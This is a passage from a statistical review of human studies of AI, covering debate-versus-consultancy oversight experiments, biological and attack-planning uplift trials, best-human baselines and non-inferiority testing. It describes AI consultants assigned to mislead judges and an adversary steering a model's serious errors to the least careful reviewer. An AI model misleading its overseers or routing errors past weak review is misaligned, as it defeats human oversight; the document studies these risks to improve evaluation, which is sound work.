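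In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also asked each participant to judge a single case. The 507 online participants used one of five procedures to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Participants chose an answer before and after the session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (P = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

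The before-and-after test compares each judge with themselves, so it accounts for stable differences in what people knew. Where judges discussed the answer in groups, the analysis treated each discussion room as a cluster. This analysis handles dependence between judgements more carefully than the other experiments do, but the main result is less secure than its P value suggests. The percentages come from 92 people in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, the score expected from guessing. If the debate had only prompted everyone to guess again, their accuracy would have risen by about 9 points on average. The consultancy group started at 51%, so guessing again would not have raised its expected accuracy.

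The final accuracy of 57.6% has an interval from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The 9-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy has an interval from about −6 to 24 points. Before the experiment, Carro and colleagues calculated that 200 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect. In a comparison of two groups, a medium effect is half a standard deviation, or 25 points on a question that people answer correctly about half the time. Detecting a 9-point difference would take nearly 500 people per group.

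### Why early and later debate results differ

Parrish and colleagues found that arguments did not help judges, while Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found that debate did. The experiments made different comparisons, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. The 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had arguments with judges who had the same story and quotations without them. The later experiments mainly compared debate with consultancy, in which an adviser tried to mislead the judge half of the time. Debate could therefore improve on consultancy without adding anything to what a judge can learn by reading the source.

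Michael and colleagues offer three explanations of their own. Their judges could not see the story, while the 2022 judges could skim it and may have paid little attention to the arguments. Their judges could also question the debaters. And their debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked having the opponent expose the lie in another round.

Parrish and colleagues had suspected that the problem was arguments written independently of each other, but adding rebuttals in their second experiment did not help. They also reported that nearly a quarter of the workers they surveyed had come to mistrust and ignore the arguments. After the second experiment, they pointed to questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, where both answers were partly defensible.

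Judge skill is a weaker explanation. The later experiments used selected judges, but so did the second 2022 experiment, which kept the best half of its pilot group and still found no effect. The COVID-19 experiment recruited judges online based on their beliefs about the disease and found that debate beat consultancy. Skilled judges would also tend to do better under every method, raising the baseline as well as the result for debate. Skill could explain the conflict only if skilled judges benefit more from debate than less skilled judges do, and none of these experiments had enough judges to test that well.

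Judges really did differ in skill. In the first 2022 experiment, workers who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.43. The true correlations in skill were probably higher, because each worker's accuracy was a noisy measure of skill.

Practice seems to have only a small effect. In that experiment, workers improved by about 4 points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, and by a similar amount in every condition, so the comparison between conditions hardly changed. Bowman and colleagues' judges improved by less than 1 point between the first and second halves of their assisted work. Practice specific to one method could matter more. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, so their judges had months of practice with debate before they tried consultancy. This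 could explain some of the 10-point gap between the two methods. But Khan and colleagues' judges practised both methods over five weeks before the main test, and the gap was about the same size.

The evidence on debater skill is mixed. When Michael and colleagues replaced human debaters with GPT-4, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. They infer that debate works better as debaters become more skilled. But with only 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the interval for debate's advantage runs from about −15 to +10 points, which nearly includes the 10-point advantage they found with human debaters. Their data therefore cannot establish that human and AI debaters produced different results.

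Khan and colleagues provide stronger evidence. In a further 519 judgements, although on a different set of questions, human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated. The debater with the right answer contributed to 67% of judges' mistakes in debates by choosing quotations poorly. Better debaters should choose poor quotations less often. Weak arguments are a less convincing explanation for the 2022 results, because professional writers wrote the arguments and the researchers who reviewed a sample rated them above 7 out of 10 on average.

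The best-supported explanation for why debate helped in some experiments and not others is access to information. Debate has helped most when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not read. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work reports that when judges have the same information as debaters, debate does not consistently outperform having judges answer directly. The experiments also differed in their judges, debaters, rules and questions, so this explanation remains an inference. A direct test would give the same judges the same debates, with access to the text for a random half of the questions.

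### From trained judges to ordinary reviewers

The positive results from 2023 and 2024 show that people can use debate to find the right answer under favourable conditions. Even when calculated correctly, their confidence intervals apply only to people like those who took part. Adding a random effect for each judge lets researchers generalise from 21 selected judges to others who would pass the same selection, but not to whoever reviews a model's output at a company.

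Working conditions also differed from those of ordinary review. Khan et al. paid judges $35 an hour and required a written explanation for every decision. Bowman et al. and Michael et al. told judges the correct answer after each question, which helped the judges learn when to trust the model or the debaters. Reviewers who supervise a system on questions nobody can answer would not get this feedback.

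Ordinary reviewers might gain either more or less from debate than trained judges do. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy, mainly because some judges were much easier to mislead than others. Debate could therefore help weak judges most, in which case a trained pool would understate its value. But part of the pattern may be noise, because each judge saw about 23 debates and only about 11 consultancies in which the adviser was wrong. If every judge were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a standard deviation in judges' accuracy of about 7 percentage points in debates at 88% accuracy, and 14 points in misleading consultancies at 70% accuracy.

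Results are more modest in experiments with less strictly selected judges. Carro and colleagues' participants answered correctly 58% of the time, although their questions were different and their debaters could not show them quotations from a hidden text. Sceptical judges in the COVID-19 experiment gained less than mainstream ones, so judges' prior beliefs may matter as much as their skill.

Another approach is to train models on the methods of the most successful judges. This was one motive for *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people helped by an AI system that is usually right. To identify these judges, researchers need enough judgements per person to tell skill from luck. If everyone in a group of 20 had a true accuracy of 75% and answered 12 questions, the top scorer would typically get 11 or 12 right.

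Combining several reviewers' judgements may be more practical than finding exceptional reviewers. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judgements on each question, weighting them by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. However, each judge had seen a newly generated debate, so pooling reduced the effect of bad debates as well as bad judges. A company that showed one debate to six reviewers would reduce only the effect of bad judges, and Khan and colleagues do not determine how much of the improvement came from each.

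## Skill groups and the most capable participants

Most results so far are averages over everyone in an arm. An average is a good guide when each participant adds a little to the total harm or safety. It can mislead when one successful attacker could do great damage, or when a dangerous output gets through because it reached the least careful reviewer.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose people's scores on a planning task follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and only plans that score at least 90 would work. The table compares three AI systems that each raise the average score by 4 points.

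| Who gains | Average gain | Share of people scoring at least 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | 0 | 2.3% |
| Everyone, by 4 points | 4 | 3.6% |
| The weakest fifth, by 20 points | 4 | 2.3% |
| The strongest fifth, by 20 points | 4 | 15.9% |

The last system multiplies the number of workable plans by seven, while the one that helps only the weakest fifth of participants adds none. All three systems have the same average effect, so they appear equally dangerous by that measure.

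Besides the average effect, researchers can estimate the effect of AI within a skill group, such as specialists, or at the top of the score distribution. For the latter, they can compare the best tenth of scores in each arm or the share of participants who score above a high threshold. The two effects can differ because the people who perform best with AI may not be those who would have done best without it. For example, a mediocre biologist who is very good with language models might overtake the specialists, which would raise the top scores even if the specialists gained nothing.

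The choice of measure also changes how many participants a trial needs. If AI helps only the strongest fifth, detecting the 4-point rise in the average takes about 530 people per arm, while detecting the rise from 2.3% to 15.9% takes 67. If AI helps everyone by 4 points, detecting the effect takes 393 people per arm using the average and about 2,600 using the other measure.

Measuring the top of a distribution precisely takes a large sample. If scores follow a bell curve, estimating the 90th percentile as precisely as the mean takes almost three times as many people. Estimating the 99th percentile that precisely takes about 14 times as many, and a trial with ten people per arm is too small to give a useful estimate of it.

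In oversight, the least skilled participants may matter more than the most skilled. Suppose nine of ten reviewers each catch 95% of a model's serious errors, and the tenth catches 50%. If errors are assigned to reviewers at random, the team catches 90.5% of them, and the tenth reviewer accounts for more than half of the misses. A tool that raises the nine good reviewers to 99% would raise the team's average to 94.1%, and training that raises only the tenth reviewer to 90% would raise it to 94.5%. But if someone can send a serious error to the tenth reviewer on purpose, it will get through 50% of the time with the tool and 10% of the time with the training.

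### Why small studies cannot settle who gains most

Suppose half of a trial's participants are specialists and half are novices, and half of each group gets the AI system. With N people in total, researchers estimate the average effect by comparing two arms of N/2 people, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. To find out which group gains more, they subtract the novices' gain from the specialists'. That calculation uses four groups of N/4 people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large.

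Detecting a difference between the groups' gains takes four times as many people as detecting the average gain if the two are the same size, and sixteen times as many if the difference is half as large. Statisticians call such a difference between subgroups an interaction, the term used in the title of Gelman (2018), *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*.

The table applies this to a trial of 126 people, which has 80% power to detect an average gain of 10 points when the standard deviation is 20.

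| Specialists' gain | Novices' gain | Power to detect the difference with 126 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80% | 126 |
| 15 | 5 | 29% | 504 |
| 12.5 | 7.5 | 11% | 2,016 |

In the last row, the few trials that did find a significant difference would overestimate it more than threefold on average, as Gelman calculates.

The factor of sixteen depends on a guess that the difference is half the size of the average effect, and several readers of Gelman's post objected to it. In a 2023 follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman defends the guess as a reasonable default but accepts that some differences will be larger. Whatever the true difference is, its confidence interval will be about twice as wide as the average effect's, and wider still if the groups are unequal. If specialists make up a tenth of the sample, researchers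 need 2.8 times as many people as they would with equal groups.

A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare which results are significant. Suppose specialists and novices both gain 10 points in the trial of 126 people. Each group has only 63 members, so each has about a 50% chance of a significant result. In about half of such trials, one group's gain will be significant and the other's will not, and a careless reader will conclude that only one group benefited.

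The opposite mistake is to read a non-significant difference as evidence that both groups gain equally. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that medical trials are rarely large enough to test for differences between subgroups, so the tests can give a false sense of consistency. The same caution applies to the 153-person laboratory trial, which found no significant differences between its subgroups.

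### Do experts gain more than students or novices?

The best-known evidence that experts gain more is OpenAI's 2024 study, in which GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and students' by 0.25. If the students' scores varied about as much as the experts', the 95% confidence interval for the 0.63-point difference runs from about −0.8 to 2.1. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power could require more than 1,000 participants, and the study had 100. A larger trial would also need to give both groups the same version of GPT-4, which this study did not do.

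In Meta's hacking study, by contrast, novices gained and experts lost slightly, but neither effect was significant. These studies don't establish which group gains more.

The answer can also depend on whether a study measures gains in points or as ratios, as it did when novices took the two virology tests. If AI raises a specialist from 40 to 60 points and a novice from 10 to 25, the specialist gains more points but the novice's score grows by a larger factor.

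If the benefit of AI changes steadily with skill, a study can detect this with about a third fewer participants by analysing everyone's full skill score instead of splitting the group at the middle. Recruiting only people with very high or very low skill reduces the number further. The upper and lower halves of a bell curve average 0.8 standard deviations above and below the mean. Recruiting people 1.6 standard deviations above and below the mean would double the difference in skill between the groups, and therefore the difference in benefit. The trial would then need a quarter as many participants as one that split the group at the middle, but it would provide no direct evidence about people in between.

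### Skill at using AI

Skills other than subject knowledge can also change how much someone gains from AI. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 stressed skill with AI. One expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used AI tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about them.

Suppose skilled users gain 20 points from a model and unskilled users gain 2. In a trial where a fifth of participants are skilled, participants will gain an average of 5.6 points. If everyone becomes skilled over the next few years, the average gain will rise to 20, although the model hasn't changed. Another practitioner complained that studies often measure how well people use AI now, when a developer deciding on a release wants to know how well people will use it after years of practice.

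Paskov and colleagues report four remedies. Researchers can screen applicants for skill with AI, train everyone beforehand, balance the arms on previous experience, or adjust for skill in the analysis. In the invented example, screening out unskilled users would raise the estimate from 5.6 points to 20. Training would raise it to somewhere between those figures, depending on how much people learned. Balancing and adjustment would leave the average at 5.6 but make it more precise. Because screening and training change which effect a trial measures, readers can't interpret the result unless the report describes them.

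Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their 16 interviewees were too small to compare how much skilled and unskilled users benefited. The 16 studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, but only three had more than 1,000. With the median of 110 participants, a trial with two equal arms and two equal skill groups could reliably detect a difference in benefit between the skill groups only if it exceeded one standard deviation.

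### Stand-ins for malicious actors

Seven of the 16 studies tried to assess worst-case misuse by an attacker. Researchers cannot recruit attackers, so they study students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. Paskov and colleagues point out that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects, which makes it risky to extrapolate from these participants.

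Cost limits recruitment too. One interviewee studied law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

Incentives can make participants behave more like determined attackers, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat. A large bonus for finishing might lead some control participants to use a chatbot secretly, which would shrink the measured uplift. Practitioners suggested monitoring the control group, blocking AI sites on its computers, and letting participants admit violations after the study without penalty.

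A confidence interval doesn't cover any of this uncertainty, because a larger sample of students only makes the estimate for students more precise. Paskov and colleagues therefore advise basing policy on several studies with different designs. Their own evidence has a similar limitation, since only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

### When the baseline is the best human

Some studies compare a model with their best participant. That baseline depends on the number of participants, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional.

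If performance follows a bell curve, the best of five people will score on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 will score 1.54 above, and the best of 25 will score 1.97 above. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, those scores are 73, 81 and 89. A model that scored 85 would usually beat the best of 10 people and lose to the best of 25, even though only the size of the group had changed.

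The best score also partly reflects luck. The top scorer among ten people has an expected score of 81 points, but would average only about 65 on a second attempt if half of the variation in scores comes from stable skill.

When two arms differ in size, the larger one tends to have the higher best score even if the treatment has no effect. In RAND's attack-planning study, eight teams had a language model and four did not. The best team with a model scored 5.11 and the best without one scored 4.32, a gap of 0.79 points. Even if the models had no effect, the best of eight teams would be expected to beat the best of four by about 0.35 points, nearly half of that gap.

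#### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts at designing machine-learning experiments. The model or expert proposes each experiment and interprets the result, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Every participant works with the same agent, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Models that do this well could speed up AI research, which is the concern behind METR's studies of developers.

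The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the human baseline needs 20 hours of computing to reach a given score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its lead in final results was smaller, at 1.14 times the human baseline (1.01 to 1.31).

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. The experts were spread over eight tasks, with at least two on each, so the baseline is typically the best of about three people. The best of three has an expected lead of 0.85 standard deviations over the average expert, according to the CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic*. The expected lead for the best of 24 would be 1.95 standard deviations.

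With only three people, the baseline also depends heavily on who signs up. There is a one-in-eight chance that all three, including the "best human", will be below the median expert.

The table illustrates how much recruitment could matter if an expert one standard deviation above the average needed half as much computing to reach the same score. The halving is an assumption, because TasteVal reports large variation between its experts but doesn't give a figure for this effect.

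| Experts per task | Expected lead of the best over the average expert | Opus 5.5's multiplier against the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 1.1 |

With 25 experts per task, the model's lead would almost disappear. The 200 human attempts required would cost about $1.8 million, at an average of $9,123 each.

The published interval does not account for this. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by resampling the tasks and the model's attempts while keeping each task's human result fixed. Resampling tasks captures some of the luck in recruitment, because the model gets a higher multiplier on tasks with weak experts than on tasks with strong ones. It does not capture the effect of adding experts to every task, which would raise all the baselines together.

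The comparison favours the humans in one respect, because Opus 5.5's multiplier is an average over several attempts at each task, while the baseline is the best human attempt. The model's lead over an average expert would be larger.

Recruitment affects the trend over time less than it affects any one model's multiplier. A stronger human baseline would divide every model's multiplier by roughly the same number, leaving the growth rate about the same, though Jaffe and Sherburn caution that it could also change the growth rate. They estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would overtake the best of 25 experts only three or four months later than the best of three.

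Whether the best human is the right comparison depends on the decision. A company choosing between a model and its best researcher needs to compare those two. The typical researcher is a better reference for forecasting how much AI would speed up a whole research field.

### Should trials recruit novices or experts?

People who study biological risk disagree about which participants tell us more. The two randomised laboratory trials described earlier recruited only novices.

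The main reason to study novices is that there are far more of them than specialists. Suppose there are a thousand untrained people for every specialist, and people in both groups are equally likely to want to cause harm. If AI raises a specialist's chance of success from 10% to 20%, it adds one success for every ten specialists who try. Raising an untrained person's chance from zero to 1 in 10,000 would add the same number of successes overall. Specialists may also gain less from AI, because they already know much of what a model could tell them.

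Novices are also easier to study. Researchers can recruit them in large numbers with a simple eligibility rule, and their scores should vary less than those of a group that mixes recent graduates with senior scientists.

Supporters of expert trials reply that past attackers were often not novices. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to develop biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science. US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior researcher at an Army biodefence laboratory. A trained person who lacks one piece of knowledge may need only a little help.

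Another argument for expert trials is that they give earlier warning than novice trials. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they may benefit from a model long before a novice does. If developers wait for novices to succeed in the laboratory before adding safeguards, the models may already have been helping experts for some time.

Whether novices or experts benefit first probably depends on what holds them back. If the obstacle is knowledge, a model must provide knowledge that its user lacks, which it will do for novices long before it does for experts. Novices' large gains in written trials fit this pattern. Experts may benefit first when the difficulty lies in judging advice and carrying it out. The Active Site trial seems closer to this second case, since the models' wrong advice misled many novices. But there is no comparable laboratory trial of experts, so it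 is unknown whether experts would have gained more.

If novices are so numerous that a success rate of 1 in 10,000 matters, no feasible trial can measure that rate directly. A trial with 77 novices in the AI arm and no successes could rule out only success rates above about 4%. Novice trials can still show whether AI helps people through the individual steps, but estimating the risk from a very large population requires assumptions about how those steps combine.

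Success rates in expert trials are high enough to measure, but detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes 197 people per arm, and few specialists can spare weeks for a study. A within-subject design would need fewer participants if carry-over between conditions were small.

A trial could also recruit both groups. It would need twice as many people to measure each group's gain as precisely as a trial of one group does. Showing which group gains more could take several times that number. A developer may not need to know this, because the model needs stronger safeguards if it gives either group a dangerous amount of help.

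## What a non-significant result supports

Developers sometimes have to choose a model's safeguards after a trial in which AI made no statistically significant difference. The model may have helped very little, or the trial may have been too small or too noisy to show how much it helped. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, say that reporting such results as "no effect" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

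The confidence interval shows whether a non-significant result is evidence against a large effect or is inconclusive. Suppose two trials both estimate that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.1, and neither result is significant. If the first trial's 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 1.3, AI probably didn't help much. If the second trial's interval runs from 0.3 to 4, AI may have quadrupled the success rate, so we learn very little from the trial.

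### Testing against a limit fixed in advance

An equivalence test turns this comparison into a formal rule. Researchers set an upper and a lower limit at the smallest effect in each direction that would matter in practice, and run a one-sided test against each limit. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, they conclude that any effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between the limits, because a 90% interval leaves 5% at each end. Uplift research has no convention like the one in drug testing, which Tomek and colleagues give as an example. There, two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between them lies within 0.80 to 1.25.

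An uplift trial usually needs only the upper limit, because the danger is a model that makes novices more successful. A test against a single limit is called a non-inferiority test. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) includes a version for drug safety, in which researchers show that a treatment does not raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount. In an uplift trial, success at the dangerous task replaces the side effect, and the upper end of the 95% interval has to fall below the limit.

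A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. An ordinary test assumes that AI has no effect, and a small, noisy trial will usually fail to reject that assumption. A non-inferiority test assumes that the uplift is at least as large as the limit, so the same trial will usually fail to rule out a dangerous uplift. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, argue that in public health and regulation it is often more important to avoid wrongly concluding that there is no difference. They doubt that many researchers know they can choose which assumption to start from.

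If a share p of people succeed in both arms and R is the limit on the risk ratio, the number of people needed for 80% power is roughly

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − p) / (p × (ln R)²)

The table uses the Active Site trial's control rate of 6.6% and assumes that AI has no effect.

| Gain to rule out | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Fivefold | 86 |
| Threefold | 185 |
| Twofold | 464 |
| 1.5-fold | 1,356 |
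| 1.25-fold | 4,477 |

The European Medicines Agency advises against choosing a limit because it is achievable. That would rule out declaring that only a fivefold gain matters because the team can afford only 80 people per arm. If no feasible trial can rule out an important difference, researchers should say so. The agency also strongly discourages setting or changing the limit after seeing the data, since a developer who already knew that an interval ended at 2.6 could pick a limit of 2.7.

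Even a limit fixed in advance does not protect against an insensitive trial. Anything that blurs the difference between the arms makes a positive finding less likely in an ordinary trial, but it makes false reassurance more likely in a non-inferiority trial. Control participants who secretly use a chatbot blur the difference, as do experts who help anyone who gets stuck. Floor effects can be just as misleading. Suppose researchers want to rule out a rise of 10 percentage points, and the task is so hard that nobody in either arm of 77 people succeeds. The interval for the difference would extend only about 5 points on either side of zero, so the model would pass even though the trial provided no information about its effect.

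Drug researchers can check for this problem with a three-arm trial that includes both a placebo and an established drug. If the established drug does no better than the placebo, the trial could not have detected a difference. An uplift trial could likewise give a third arm a human tutor. If tutored novices did no better than the controls, a null result for AI would be weak evidence that AI does not help.

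### What the laboratory trial rules out

The risk ratio for completing all three core tasks in the Active Site trial was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A fivefold gain is well outside that interval, but a doubling is inside it. The narrower 90% interval ends at about 2.2, so it doesn't exclude a doubling either.

The exclusion of a fivefold gain is fairly robust. Four people in the AI arm completed the tasks, and ten would have had to complete them for the interval, calculated the same way, to include a fivefold gain. Even a 99% interval would end at about 3.6. The exclusion of smaller gains is less robust. For example, the trial excludes a 2.8-fold gain, but with one more completion in the AI arm, the interval would have extended to about 3.1 and included it.

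Hong and colleagues designed the trial to look for a benefit and set no limit in advance, so these statements describe the data and are not the results of a planned test. They conclude in their summary that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase completion. That is fair if "substantially" means more than about 2.6 times, but the question is still open for a reader who would call a doubling substantial. They also caution that the trial may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk, partly because novices are getting better at using AI and developers are building better tools around the models.

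### Power calculated after the fact

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their study would have had if the true effect equalled the one they observed. This is called observed power. Some researchers then treat high observed power as evidence that AI has no effect, reasoning that the study should have detected one. Hoenig and Heisey show that this cannot work, because the P value already determines the observed power. For a one-sided test at the 5% level,

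observed power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − z)

Here z is the number of standard errors by which the estimate exceeds zero, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The P value is 1 − Φ(z), so either z or the P value determines the other.

| P value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 36% |
| 0.20 | 21% |
| 0.50 | 5% |

Among non-significant results, higher observed power also means weaker support for "no effect". In the Active Site trial, the cell culture result (P = 0.059) has an observed power of about 47%, and the result for all three core tasks (P = 0.76) has less than 1%. The cell culture result was the trial's clearest sign that AI helps, but treating higher observed power as stronger support for "no effect" would make it better evidence of no effect than the core-task result.

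Hong and colleagues calculated power differently. They took the control arm's success rate from the data but chose the effect sizes themselves, so their results did not depend on the observed risk ratio of 0.79. They reported 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling. These figures are informative about the design, which would usually have missed a doubling.

Hoenig and Heisey object to using even this kind of calculation as evidence that an effect is small. In their example, a study estimates an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255. The result just misses significance, and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The interval includes 4, so the data do not refute an effect that large, even though the study had 97% power to detect it. Power describes how often a design would detect a given effect, so 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds doesn't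 mean there is a 73% chance that AI failed to triple them.

Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating power after data collection, using an effect size based on outside evidence, to check for exaggerated results. *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) criticizes researchers for often treating power calculated beforehand as desirable in all cases and power calculated afterwards as suspect. The criticism is reasonable, because guessing the effect size before collecting data doesn't make the guess more reliable. These views are compatible with Hoenig and Heisey's proof, which concerns power calculated from the observed effect.

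Wagenmakers, Verhagen and colleagues (2015) point out in *A power fallacy* that a particular result from a low-power experiment can be highly informative, because power is an average over hypothetical experiments. For example, if all five people with AI in the Los Alamos pilot had succeeded and all five controls had failed, the probability of such a split by chance would have been 1 in 252.

### What forecasters made of the result

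In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues studied how the Active Site result changed people's views of risk. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the result was known. The table shows the respondents' median predictions for completing all three core tasks.

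| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust because it held in more than 75% of their resamples of the forecasters. The usual standard is 95%, so this is weak support, and none of their tests of differences between the groups was significant. Superforecasters may well be better than virologists at predicting such trials, but data from one trial and 77 forecasters are not enough to establish this.

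The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result, and their median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 kept them the same. The forecasters had also seen each other's predictions by then, so the trial's result may not account for all of the change.

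A small change was reasonable because the trial could not distinguish well between no effect and a doubling of the success rate. Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with AI. If AI had no effect, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either arm, and the chance of exactly four coming from the AI arm is 25%. If AI doubled the success rate, each was about twice as likely to come from the AI arm as from the other arm, and the chance falls to 10%. If AI multiplied the success rate by five, the chance is 0.8%. The result is about 31 times as likely under no effect as under a fivefold gain, but only 2.4 times as likely under no effect as under a doubling.

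Whether this non-significant result justifies releasing a model without safeguards depends on how large a gain would be dangerous and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 20 times as bad as adding needless safeguards to a harmless one. Safeguards are then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A developer who began with even odds between no effect and a fivefold gain would, after this result, put the chance of the fivefold gain at 3% and could release the model without safeguards. If the dangerous gain were a doubling instead, a developer who began with even odds would still put its chance at 29% and should add safeguards.

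Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what results from a future trial would make them more concerned. If 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the controls succeeded, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%, about twice the original figure. The forecasters evidently considered the trial relevant, but they expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to produce a much smaller increase in outbreak risk. Their answers suggest that a fivefold limit on that gain would be too lax for a developer who considers a doubling of outbreak risk unacceptable.

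We can use these estimates to judge what a better trial is worth. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, a rise in its probability from 0.3% to 0.7% would add $4 billion to the expected damage in one year. A trial with 880 participants would cost about $11 million. If it had a 1% chance of leading someone to prevent that rise, its expected benefit would be $40 million. The forecasts are guesses about a very rare event, but the trial would still be worth its cost unless they overstate the rise by a factor of more than three.

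### The case for description

Romero-Severson and colleagues draw a more radical lesson from their ten-person pilot, arguing that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies" because participants vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what people do, including the number and type of mistakes at each stage. They also see less need for a statistical test because they think nobody currently uses these studies to make a yes-or-no decision.

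Close observation can reveal things that a success rate doesn't show. In an early version of the pilot, a model that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This suggested that models fail at guiding people through the use of equipment, and that developers might restrict the help models give with it. The later review of notebooks and transcripts from the Active Site trial explained why so many people failed at cloning, which could not be learned from the P value.

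Statistical methods are designed to measure averages despite variation between people, so that variation is a poor reason to give up on them. A comparison of five people with a model and five without it can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is or whether AI caused it. The claim about decisions is also doubtful, since Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, partly because of the ratio in a planning trial with 8 to 10 people per group.

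Description is a particularly weak basis for reassurance. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for the size of the AI arm: one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. An attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would make about 100 attempts on average, so a success rate of 1% could matter, and the rule calls for 100 participants. But if the success rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 participants would succeed.

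Their longer-term proposal is less opposed to statistics than their argument about power is. They recommend large laboratory studies, possibly run by a consortium, to find out where AI helps. Researchers would then turn those points into automated tests for new models. The studies would still need enough participants to distinguish points where AI helps from those where a few people happened to do well.

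### The case for a stricter threshold

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite view. It uses a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims because early studies set precedents in a young field, researchers have many ways to analyse their data, and others may act on the results. Replications and very large preregistered trials may use a less strict threshold.

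Lowering the two-sided significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 replaces 1.96 in the sample-size formula with 2.81. To keep 80% power, the sample must grow by a factor of (2.81 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)², or 1.70, so a trial that needed 63 people per arm now needs 107. If researchers can recruit only 63 per arm, power falls from 80% to 50%.

If developers ran 1,000 uplift trials with that smaller sample, and AI had a real effect of the planned size in half of them and no effect in the other half, about 100 of the 500 real effects would go undetected at the usual significance threshold, and about 12 of the 500 useless systems would appear to help. At the stricter threshold, 250 real effects would go undetected and about one useless system would appear to help. Developers would therefore avoid 11 false alarms but miss 150 more cases of real uplift. The stricter threshold is worthwhile only if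 a false alarm does more than about 13 times as much harm as a missed danger, and in biosecurity a missed danger probably does more harm than a false alarm.

The stricter threshold suits oversight experiments better because a false positive there wrongly reassures people that a method works. That could easily do 13 times as much harm as a false negative, which only delays a useful method until someone tests it again.

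The 0.005 standard would also suit claims that a model is safe. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests equivalence testing where researchers expect little or no effect. If they applied the 0.005 standard to each one-sided test, a developer would need a 99% interval that ended below its limit before claiming that a model gave no meaningful uplift. Small trials would then be less likely to support a claim of safety, and that caution is appropriate when a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm.

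### The case for estimation and pooling

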